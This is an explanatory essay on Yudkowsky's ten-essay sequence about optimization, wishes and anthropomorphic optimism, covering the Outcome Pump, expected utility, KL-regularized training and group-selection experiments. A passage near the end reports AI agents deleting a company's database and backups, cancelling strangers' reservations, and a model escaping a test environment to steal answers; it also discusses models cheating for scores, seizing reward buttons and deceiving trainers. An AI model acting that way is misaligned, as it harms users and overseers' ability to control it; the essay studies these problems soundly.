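# Yudkowsky's "Fragile Purposes": ten essays on optimization, wishes and anthropomorphic optimism

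## The ten essays and their account of minds as optimizers

*Fragile Purposes* is a sequence of ten short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and theorist of artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essays discuss what it means for a person, an evolving species, a machine or an institution to aim at something, and how the aim gets lost when somebody tries to express it as a wish, a rule or a measure. Yudkowsky wrote them in 2007 and 2008 for Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. According to the EA Forum, he founded the community blog LessWrong in March 2009, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. In 2015 MIRI published 333 of his posts as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, divided into sequences lettered A to Z. The ten essays are sequence M, in Book III,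 "The Machine in the Ghost", between a sequence on evolution and one on words.

The book was the first to group these ten essays. None of them appears in the LessWrong wiki's *Original Sequences*, a list of the sequences that existed before it. In *Minds*, the introduction to Book III, the book's editor, Rob Bensinger, describes the ten as a bridge from human thinking and evolution to "minds and goal-directed systems at their most general". Their order is also editorial rather than chronological. *Belief in Intelligence*, which opens the sequence, is the latest of the ten, and the earliest, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, comes sixth. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" dates from November 2007 but comes eighth, after four essays from 2008, so readers of the book, unlike the essay's first readers, read it as an application of a general theory. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*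 first appeared as "Optimization and the Singularity". Bensinger explains that Yudkowsky later came to favor "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's older term, to keep his views apart from those of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil.

| Place in the book | Essay | First published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Belief in Intelligence* | 25 October 2008 |
| 2 | *Humans in Funny Suits* | 30 July 2008 |
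| 3 | *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* | 23 June 2008 |
| 4 | *Ghosts in the Machine* | 17 June 2008 |
| 5 | *Artificial Addition* | 20 November 2007 |
| 6 | *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* | 15 November 2007 |
| 7 | *Leaky Generalizations* | 22 November 2007 |
| 8 | *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | 24 November 2007 |
| 9 | *Anthropomorphic Optimism* | 4 August 2008 |
| 10 | *Lost Purposes* | 25 November 2007 |

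### Foreseeing the end without the steps

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky does not know what move Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will make next, and he asks what it then means to believe that Kasparov plays brilliantly. He imagines Kasparov playing against Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player guessing the next move can only pick the one that looks best to him, so he would guess the same move for Kasparov as for Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is better affects how he expects the game to end. He puts most of his probability on the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov wins, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against his belief.

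A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through a strange city is in the same position. At each crossing he has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because ordinary forecasting works differently. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are and running a model forward. Simple systems allow a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after any even number of minutes and tails after any odd number. The passenger can predict the destination but not the steps in between. He doesn't even need to know the starting point, since his friend would reach the airport from a different house by different streets. He does need to know that his friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough and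 knows the city.

In repeated cases, a track record can predict outcomes as well as knowledge of the goal does. Kasparov usually beats grandmasters, lifts to the airport usually arrive, and a chess rating forecasts results without reference to goals. Knowing the goal helps when circumstances change. If a flood closes the usual bridge, a passenger who has only counted past journeys over it has little to go on, while one who knows where the driver is trying to go expects a detour to the same terminal. But if the passenger is wrong about the goal, his forecast will fail more reliably with a more skillful driver.

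Yudkowsky thinks "intelligence" is too narrow a name for what makes such forecasts possible, and he prefers "optimization process". This is any process that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering (a ranking from best to worst) and would be very unlikely to come about by chance. Planning is one example. Natural selection is another, although no one holds the preferences and the ranking consists only of better replicators becoming more common. Yudkowsky grants in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that neither people nor evolution have consistent preferences, so the term is an approximation for both. The results of optimization also need not be ones a person would like, as biologists discovered after expecting natural selection to find humane solutions.

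### Optimization in bits

Shuffle the parts of a car at random and the heap will almost certainly not roll, let alone drive. In *Optimization*, a companion post of September 2008 that is not among the ten, Yudkowsky turns this observation into a measure. His example is a Toyota Corolla, with something like 10²⁹ atoms. Take all the states that those atoms might have been in. Pick out the ones that rank at least as high as the state actually reached, by the preference ordering of the process under study, and divide their number by the total. The smaller the share, the more powerful the process. The reciprocal of the share, as a logarithm to base 2, gives the power in bits:

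bits = log₂ (all possible states ÷ states at least as good as the one reached)

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits, because twenty doublings make 1,048,576.

For example, six books on a shelf can stand in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Suppose their owner wants them in alphabetical order and ranks an arrangement lower for every pair in the wrong order. If she sorts them perfectly, only 1 arrangement in 720 is as good, so she has exerted log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, of optimization. If she leaves one neighboring pair swapped, six arrangements are at least as good as hers: the perfect one and the five with a single swap of neighbors. That is 1 arrangement in 120, or about 6.9 bits.

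These numbers depend on two choices, the space of possible states and the preference ordering over them, and examining the shelf can't settle either one. If each book may also face spine in or spine out, every order splits into 64 states, and the perfect shelf with all its spines showing scores about 15.5 bits instead of 9.5, though the owner has not moved a book. If she cared only about having the atlas at the left-hand end, 120 of the 720 orders would have satisfied her, and the same arrangement would score 2.6 bits. For cars or futures, there is no agreed list of states. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains, and he offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

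The freedom to choose the preference ordering is the worse problem. Any arrangement of the six books scores the full 9.5 bits if the owner says afterwards that she wanted exactly that arrangement. A reader commented on the post that, without some narrow prior expectation about preferences, an observer could explain any behavior as the optimization of something. The reply in the thread was that beliefs about preferences have to yield predictions beforehand, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Yudkowsky's post contains a version of the same test, based on Occam's razor. Describing a system by its goals and its power is worthwhile only if that makes the whole description of its behavior shorter. This seems a good way to decide when talk of goals is useful, but it does not provide a neutral scale for comparing a beaver with a chess program or a government.

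The measure also leaves out the resources spent. A person who tries all 720 orders and keeps the best one scores as high as a librarian who gets it right at a glance. Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing optimization power by the resources spent, and calls efficient optimization "intelligence". By that standard evolution is stupid, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. The bits also can't be credited to a single mind. Another reader remarked that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might put together a motor vehicle, and on a desert island perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he wrote "optimization process" and not "optimizer", because a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

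### An optimizer that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky applies the idea most ambitiously in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which separates what a process optimizes from the structure of the process itself. Natural selection has produced butterflies and cats, but genes have very rarely changed how selection works. Sex, cells and DNA are exceptions, and biologists build their histories of life around them. Humans invented writing and science with brains whose basic layout has not changed since the first farmers. In both histories, the part that does the optimizing is on a protected level that its own products cannot change. An AI that could rewrite its own program all the way down would have no such level, because the things it could not change (at first the machine code, later the laws of physics) would not be doing the optimizing. Each improvement could make the AI better at finding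 the next, so Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should extrapolate from past curves of biological or economic growth to such an AI. He considers the objection that each further step might require exponentially more rewriting. His answer is that roughly constant selection on the human line did not take exponentially more time for each step. He calls his argument "mere analogic reasoning", and the answer about human ancestry is especially weak, because selection worked on that lineage from outside and the question is about a system that revises itself.

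Hanson disputed the conclusion at length, and MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In May 2026, Jack Clark judged in *Import AI 455* that AI systems could automate a major component of AI research and development, including writing code and tests. That summer, there was still little evidence that AI agents could carry out open-ended research, as opposed to narrow tasks with checkable answers.

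### What belongs to outcomes and what belongs to actions

A preference ordering is enough to judge a finished shelf. Choosing an action whose result is uncertain takes more, and in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* Yudkowsky sets out what it takes. His ideal decision-maker has a sister with pneumonia, and consists of four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
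- a list of actions: give her penicillin, or don't;
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker values it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- conditional probabilities, which say how likely each outcome is given each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3.

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action:

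EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The expected utility of giving penicillin is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The decision-maker gives the injection because its expected utility is higher.

With only two outcomes, a ranking would have led to the same choice. Adding a third outcome shows why utilities have to be numbers. Suppose an operation is certain to save the sister's life but leave her an invalid. Everyone may agree that full recovery is best and death is worst. But the operation is a better choice than penicillin if life as an invalid has a utility of 0.95, and a worse one if that utility is 0.8.

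The word "want" covers both saving the sister and giving her penicillin. Her life is a terminal value, wanted for itself, while the injection has only instrumental value, which comes from what the decision-maker expects it to lead to. Yudkowsky notes that he would withhold the penicillin if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, which makes even her life look conditional on its consequences. The formalism removes this difficulty by treating a whole course of events as one outcome. The outcome "she recovers and the Earth is gone" has very low utility because the loss of everything else outweighs the value her life still has.

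Penicillin has no utility of its own in any of the four lists, so its value depends entirely on the probabilities. A brother who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would fight to keep it away from her, even though his utility function had not changed.

Yudkowsky uses the difference between utility and expected utility against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, and that a mother helps her son because believing he is well makes her happy. Somebody objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others because it felt important to her. Yudkowsky's response is "TYPE ERROR", the error a programmer gets for supplying one kind of data where the program requires another. The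 philosopher has switched from a claim about utilities, which belong to outcomes, to one about expected utility, which belongs to actions.

Suppose a mother values only her own states of mind, and rates being dead at 0 and living on in grief at 0.2. Pushing her son clear would kill her, so it has an expected utility of 0, and she stays on the curb. Another mother rates every outcome in which her son lives at 1 and every outcome in which he dies at 0. For her, pushing him clear has an expected utility close to 1, so she jumps. Both chose the action with the highest expected utility, as anyone who decides by this rule does. That a mother "valued the choice" is therefore true of both and cannot show that she was selfish. The second mother had to imagine her son alive in order to choose, and the imagining took place in her head, but she was imagining a living boy and acted to bring that future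 about.

Pointing out the type error refutes only the version of egoism that no behavior could contradict. A more careful egoist could avoid the error by saying that the mother considered years of guilt worse than death, which is a testable claim about outcomes. As Yudkowsky notes, someone who cared only about her own mind would be indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind was the same. If the egoist is right, the mother should accept a drug that would leave her happily convinced that the boy was safe while the truck hit him, but it is hard to believe that most parents would.

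Instrumental values reappear when the decision-maker has to find a plan in reasonable time. A plan is a sequence of acts, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can weigh them all. A planner saves effort by noticing that some state usually leads to what she wants, then looking for a way to reach it. For example, chocolate is at the supermarket, the car goes to the supermarket, and the keys open the car. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only this shortcut, which is useful as long as the regularity holds. Someone who wants to get into her car does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, and when she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she takes the keys back out of her pocket. People are good at making such adjustments to plans they made themselves that morning, but much worse at adjusting the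 routines of a school or company, which can continue for decades after they stop serving their purpose.

People also confuse terminal and instrumental values when they argue. Yudkowsky suspects that "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief because the brain does not label its values as terminal or instrumental. Two people who both want less crime but disagree about what a ban would do can end up taking each other for sociopaths. Reducing crime is itself valued for the sake of human lives and happiness, and a defender of gun rights may also value freedom, either for itself or as a means to something else. Nobody can list all their values and how they connect. People find out what they value by asking themselves what they would do in various dilemmas, and they often get it wrong. This does little harm while they act for themselves, but it becomes a practical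 problem when they hand the goal to something else, such as the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky's imaginary wish-granting device, because they then have to write down a utility function they have never seen.

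## The burning building and what a wish leaves out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. Nobody is close enough to hear a shout. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. For example, if its owner sets it to keep resetting until its sensors detect that a tossed coin has landed heads, the coin will land heads. The device has no mind and can't break the laws of physics. If the outcome is too improbable, the time machine fails mechanically before the outcome occurs.

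To get more or less of something, the user adjusts the future function, which sets the probability of a reset for each possible outcome. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favor of tails. Suppose a mysterious machine spits out money and the user wants as much as possible. The user might set the reset probability at 99.999999% for a $10 payout and 99.99999% for a $100 payout. The pump then resets nearly every time in both cases, but the $100 payout is ten times as likely to avoid a reset.

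The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software match the rest of her body, and sets the future function to her distance from the center of the building. The farther away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. The user presses Enter and looks around for a fire truck. Then the gas main explodes, destroying the building and throwing the mother's shattered body into the air, rapidly away from the building's former center.

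The pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. Every future function gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. But just as the user starts to reach for the button, a flaming beam drops from the sky and crushes them. The button is a second wish with the same defect as the first. It was supposed to exclude futures that the user would regret, but it excludes only those in which the user manages to press it.

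Suppose the user had ruled out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines how the Open-Source Wish Project, which drafted wishes meant to have no loopholes, would have worded the wish. It would exclude exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is out for a worker to carry out the body. Each clause reflects a judgment about one path to the goal, and there is always another path. People overlook this because a human helper would never think of blowing up the house, so "get my mother out" sounds much safer than it is.

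The mother's survival is only part of what the user wanted. A rescue that leaves her horribly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt. A fireman at the door is better than a giant purple monster that seizes and terrifies her, though the monster is better than the fire. The user would accept the family dog being killed by a car as it ran for help, but would rather the dog lived. Yudkowsky also considers a convicted murderer who dies saving her, the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor, and a mother who has only eighteen months to live anyway.

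A person's judgments about all such cases have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them all. Yudkowsky argues that this length need not be small, and that nobody can predict which of the judgments a particular wish will require. He sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, including the Outcome Pump, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie with such a morality would not need the wish, because it would already act on the values behind it.

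Taken literally, this requirement is too strong. A firefighter can carry the mother out without sharing her child's opinion of Bach. Yudkowsky could answer that a firefighter has few options and already shares the judgments that matter most in a fire, while the pump can reach almost any physically possible future. So his conclusion is best read as a claim about devices with a very wide range of options.

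### A box with a dozen keys

Instructions can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to complicated values. In *Leaky Generalizations*, Yudkowsky discusses rules that usually hold but have exceptions nobody can list in advance, such as "apples are good to eat" and "humans have ten fingers". His main example is a locked box containing a million dollars. A dozen keys control a machine that can open it. More than one sequence of key-presses works, but a sufficiently wrong sequence incinerates the money.

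The good sequences can be described briefly as the ones that make the machine open the box, but applying that description requires knowing how the machine works. They can also be described in terms of the keys alone, with a table giving the result of every possible sequence. For sequences of exactly twelve presses, that table would need 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, entries. No description is both short and confined to the keys, although some rules appear to be. Pressing a key three times in a row may open the box for most keys, but one particular key burns the money at a single press. The keys represent actions, the machine represents the world, and the open box and the incinerator represent terminal values. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental values often have no specification that is both compact and "local", meaning phrased in terms of the actions alone.

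"Don't explode the building" and "don't let her fall from a window" each rule out only one way the mother could be hurt. A wish that she be alive and unhurt an hour later rules out both, along with countless accidents nobody has thought of. The pump doesn't need a model of how gas mains explode to apply this wish, because it tests futures by letting them happen. If its sensors could recognize an unhurt woman, the wish would remove much of the trouble in the story.

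It would not settle what to do about the dog or the murderer, where the complexity is in the values themselves. Yudkowsky warns in *Leaky Generalizations* against inferring complicated goals from complicated actions. He thinks anyone's death is bad in itself, even Hitler's, but that shooting Hitler could still be right because it would save lives. So the claim that human values are complex needs separate evidence, and the examples of the dog, the murderer and the fugue provide some.

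### How hard the pump pushes

Whether the pump causes an explosion depends on how strongly its future function favors extreme outcomes. A future's chance of happening is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was without the pump) times the chance that the pump does not reset it:

P(future with pump) ∝ P(future without pump) × (1 − reset probability)

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Without the pump, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a rescuer brings the mother out and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her out.

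| Future | Prior probability | Chance of no reset, gentle setting | Product | Chance of no reset, steep setting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 10⁻² | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Explosion | 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ |

The rescue starts out 1,000 times as likely as the explosion, so the explosion becomes more likely only if the future function weights it more than 1,000 times as heavily as the rescue. The gentle setting weights it twice as heavily, which leaves the rescue 500 times as likely. The steep setting weights it a million times as heavily, which makes the explosion 1,000 times as likely as the rescue.

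Setting the function to distance rewards every extra meter the mother travels. If the user had counted all positions outside the walls as equally good, the pump would not have made the explosion any more likely relative to the rescue. The fall from the window is harder to prevent this way, because people do fall and jump from burning buildings. If a fatal fall was as likely as a rescue to begin with, even this pump would produce the two equally often. The fault is then in the wish, which left out her survival.

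Some readers have argued that certain pumps would be harmless. One pointed out that the device reruns events until the condition holds, so it has no motive to twist a wish, and a moderately unlikely outcome should usually come about in some ordinary way. Another replied that the pump works with physical probabilities, which differ from those a person would assign. If the most likely futures are those that move the least matter, a little extra heat in the right place may be more probable than a fire truck arriving five minutes early. The response was that an even smaller change would corrupt the pump's sensor, or alter a few neurons so that the mother jumps, and that a machine that works so strangely is partly to blame for the result. Yudkowsky does not describe the device precisely enough to settle this. His story supports "no wish is safe" for a pump that optimizes strongly, but not for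 every possible pump.

The gentle pump resembles a common way of training large language models, AI systems that first learn from very large amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the base model, the version they started with. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer this probability:

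P(answer) ∝ P(answer from base model) × e^(score/β)

This has the same form as the pump's formula, with the base model as the prior. If one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 485 million when β is 0.05.

In May 2025 a LessWrong user observed that solutions like the explosion had been common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but seemed uncommon in language models, and asked whether such limits on change were the reason. Reinforcement learning does seem to favor small changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that among the many ways of solving a new task, it tends toward those closest to the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. However, they were studying how much a model forgets, and a small change in the probabilities of words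 can still make a large difference to what happens. Someone on LessWrong replied that the penalty mainly keeps the sentences natural, so a model could write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat on the task. Developers can also train in several stages and measure each stage's change only from the one before, which allows small changes to add up.

### Understanding a goal and having it

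Language models have also raised the question of whether a short wish might be enough. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) took OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that one part of the problem, the "value identification problem", was easier than Yudkowsky and MIRI had suggested. The task is to produce an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when they had literally said something else. Anyone could also read its judgments. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He granted that this would not make an AI care about maximizing the function.

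Barnett's evidence for what MIRI had believed is mixed. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic depiction of AI. But Barnett also quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda, according to which a system clever enough to work out its makers' intended goals would not necessarily pursue them. Humans, for example, understand what sex evolved for but still use contraceptives. The agenda also proposed that machines learn values from data, since nobody could write them all out.

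Yudkowsky replied to this line of criticism in comments and then, in May 2024, in a note at the top of the essay. He wrote in the note that the example is not about an AI, and that he would have used an AI if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. His subject was how complex human values are, which matters because it determines how much a superintelligence would have to want, as opposed to know. In a comment from early 2024, he guessed that a system's preferences would need perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits of information about human values, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. He added that the essay leaves open whether supplying those bits is as easy as typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. A superintelligence would certainly know the information, and that would be enough to predict what people say about a mother in a fire. But the prediction requires only accurate beliefs about human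 wishes, which a system can have without sharing those wishes.

As plain text, 13,333 bits is about 1,700 characters, or less than a page. But the length a description needs depends on what its reader already knows. Someone who understands "unhurt" needs only that word, while the Outcome Pump would need it defined in terms of shapes and positions. For a language model, "do what she would want" can be a usable instruction. So the evidence since 2007 favors Barnett on how difficult it is to state human values, at least for situations that people can easily imagine and judge.

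Barnett answered the May 2024 note by saying that his claim had been narrower. He had never thought MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and had warned against that reading at the top of his post. He was talking about a function that people can consult, whereas an AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. Given such a function, developers would no longer have to make an AI care about something as complicated as human values, only about the function's output, which is much simpler to point to.

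Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function must take some physical form. If it consists of a person pressing a button, a capable AI may find that it does best by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett thought that supervisors could stay in control, because evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it and other AI tools could help. The two now disagree mainly about whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, a question the burning building example cannot settle.

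In September 2013, Bensinger separated understanding from wanting in an essay about a genie that knows what its user means and doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligence could work out its makers' true intentions but would still follow the goals they wrote into its first, much cruder version. That early version might not understand an instruction to be friendly, and the makers could not ask the finished superintelligence how to write that instruction. Barnett points out that the genie cares a great deal about its goal and is indifferent only to the intention behind it.

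Language models could understand ordinary requests before AI reached superintelligence, the reverse of the order Bensinger expected, so developers can use that understanding in training. According to Barnett, Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such language ability so early. One commenter on the dispute thought this was the important change, but warned that a model could learn to act on human values either because it cares about them or because it is deceiving its trainers.

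Barnett also asked Yudkowsky at what level of ability the trouble should begin. He asked whether it would count against the theory if a model matched a 99th-percentile human on virtual tasks lasting months, carried out instructions as people intended, and let them shut it down. This is a reasonable request, because without a threshold like this, no behavior of existing models could count against the theory.

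In January 2025 a LessWrong user asked whether language models had solved the hidden complexity of wishes, and one respondent said no. The respondent argued that any human can already answer questions about human wishes, and that people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be a safe target. Models that solve problems the way humans do would help, but only as long as they keep working that way. The respondent imagined a very large organization made up of language models, in which the department responsible for putting out a fire has no information about a grandmother in the house and might collapse the building to smother the flames. Further reinforcement learning could also lead models away from human methods, and part of the reason for building advanced AI is to solve problems that humans can't.

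Several incidents in 2026 resembled the Outcome Pump more than GPT-4's answers did. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026), Schneier and Raghavan describe an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got somebody into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. An unreleased OpenAI model, given a hacking test in an isolated environment, escaped onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

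These incidents don't establish that AI still cannot grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. The gym agent may not have known that canceling strangers' reservations was unacceptable, or it may have known but not acted on that knowledge. To find out, an investigator could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether a user would approve of the plan. If it said no, the problem would be in what guided its actions, not in its understanding.

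### Written principles in place of a single goal

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, Yudkowsky returned to the question of what an AI would want. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, considers the hope that AIs will pick up some concern for people from their training data, which includes the idea of free people getting what they want. Humans often come to care a little about concepts they happen to encounter, but the page's guess is that AIs mostly won't acquire preferences so easily. It also describes caring about people "in the right way" as a narrow target. This applies the 2007 argument to an AI's own preferences. If the AI were powerful enough, a slight concern for people that omitted most of what they value could turn out as badly as the wish about distance.

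By 2026 the discussion had moved on to written principles. Anthropic uses a long document, which it calls a constitution, to describe the character and values its Claude models should have. That year, LessWrong users debated what it implied about whether Claude would accept correction from people. Such a document avoids the worst fault of the wish about distance because it does not direct the model to maximize one quantity. Its writers can include many values, give reasons for them, and leave conflicts to the model's judgment.

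The principles are still leaky generalizations, and they depend on a reader who can supply what they leave out. Language models can do this far better than any machine that existed in 2007. But a model that understands a constitution may not act on it, since training may also reward finished tasks and high test scores, even when the model cheats to get them. Developers therefore have to test what a model does when following one of its principles would lower its score.

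## Flour beetles, calculators and the habit of expecting human reasoning

Before 1966 many serious biologists explained animal behavior by its benefit to the group. Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, among others, believed that predators voluntarily restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky tells this story in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay from the book's preceding sequence. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* uses their belief as its main example of the error it is named after, which is predicting that a non-human process will choose the solution a person would like.

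Suppose some foxes have fewer cubs than they could. Any fox nearby can eat the rabbits they spare, including foxes that breed without restraint. Those foxes have more cubs, so a gene for restraint gets rarer within that population every generation. Selection on individuals can favor small broods, as when a bird leaves more surviving young by laying four big eggs instead of eight small ones. But that bird is making the most of its own food, not saving food for others.

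Group selection, in which the differing success of whole groups drives evolution, offers a way out. If foxes live in mostly isolated groups, the unrestrained groups may eat all their rabbits and die out, while restrained groups survive and send colonists into the empty territory. For restraint to spread this way, it has to satisfy a condition:

C/B < F_ST

C is the number of offspring a fox loses by practicing restraint, and B is the total number gained by its neighbors, meaning the foxes that benefit from its restraint. F_ST describes how the population is divided up, and is the average relatedness between a randomly chosen fox and a randomly chosen neighbor. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbors raise four more, C/B is 0.25, so the neighbors must on average be more closely related than half-siblings.

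Yudkowsky cites a simulation to show how demanding the conditions for group selection are. Altruists lose 3% of their fitness, a group made up only of altruists is twice as fit as a purely selfish one, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of those that die. Altruists and selfish individuals then both persist. If groups have 50 members, or if altruists lose 6% of their fitness, only the selfish remain. Halving the benefit leaves the selfish alone or in a large majority. For altruists to survive a loss above 10%, groups can have only about five members. Yudkowsky doubts that foxes live like this. He adds that observation did more than mathematics to end the argument, because the predators in dispute did not restrain their breeding.

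### Wade's experiment

In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment that created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory. He kept 48 populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* in each treatment, starting each with 16 adults and counting the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he took the founders of the next round from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control series every population founded one successor, so only selection within populations could act. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the beetles selected for large populations averaged 178 adults and those selected for small ones averaged 20. The controls had fallen from more than 200 adults to about 50, so competition within populations was itself reducing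 their numbers.

Yudkowsky tells only the part about small populations. He writes that the adult beetles, instead of restraining their breeding, "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Goldsby and colleagues confirm that cannibalism was more common where Wade had favored small populations. They mention no preference for females, and Yudkowsky supports that detail only with a general citation of Wade's 1976 paper. The detail is doubtful because male and female larvae look alike, and entomologists normally sex flour beetles as pupae. Wade also attributed the differences in numbers to traits other than cannibalism, including fecundity and development time. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the cannibalism, for which the evidence is good.

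Yudkowsky leaves out a result that complicates his moral. When Wade selected for large populations, the beetles ate one another less. A beetle gains by eating its neighbors' eggs, so this restraint benefited the group at some cost to the individual, much as the group selectionists had imagined. Wade's selection for small populations also didn't quite test their idea. Wynne-Edwards had in mind groups that survive because their food lasts, whereas Wade selected groups by their number of adults, regardless of what kept that number low. If low numbers protect the food supply, cannibalism protects it as well as restrained breeding does.

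The flour beetle experiment is evidence that group selection can work, though it is also evidence against a forecast of what group selection would produce. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes the beetles as early evidence that selection acting on groups is real and measurable.

Later experiments gave more pleasant results. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, published by ProSocial World and written by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a longtime advocate of group selection, describes how William Muir of Purdue University bred hens for egg production in two ways. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were the hens that most suppressed their cagemates. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose 160% in six generations.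 Indiana University reports that deaths from pecking also fell, from 68% in the early generations to under 9% by the sixth. A forecaster who had learned from Wade's beetles to expect the ugliest outcome would have been wrong about the second method. To predict both results, the forecaster would have had to ask which hens each method favored.

Not every attempt succeeded. Baer and colleagues (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, selected groups of fish for larger and smaller populations and saw no evolutionary response. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, kept parasitic wasps in vials of five females and selected for larger populations. The average population size did not rise, although the sex ratio changed. Dimond points out that the definition of "group" determines whether the experiment was a failed case of group selection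 or did not involve group selection at all. This ambiguity helps explain why biologists have argued about the subject for sixty years.

In the largest recent survey, *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Wade and colleagues (2026) found 280 studies, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in the wild, that support selection at more than one level. They counted a study as support if it measured selection at different levels, even if selection on individuals turned out to be stronger. They left out papers that offered group selection only as a possible explanation, and studies that found no group effect may never have been published. The count therefore shows that multilevel selection occurs in many kinds of organism, but it can't show how often selection on groups outweighs selection on individuals. Muir and colleagues (2013), in *Multilevel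 Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, write that most biologists consider the classical version of group selection, in which whole groups reproduce or die out, an improbable source of cooperation. Yudkowsky's position is compatible with most of this. He accepts that group selection revived "in drastically different form", and that evolved ways of punishing cheats, which the early theorists had not proposed, would change the calculation entirely.

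### Why the pleasant solution comes to mind first

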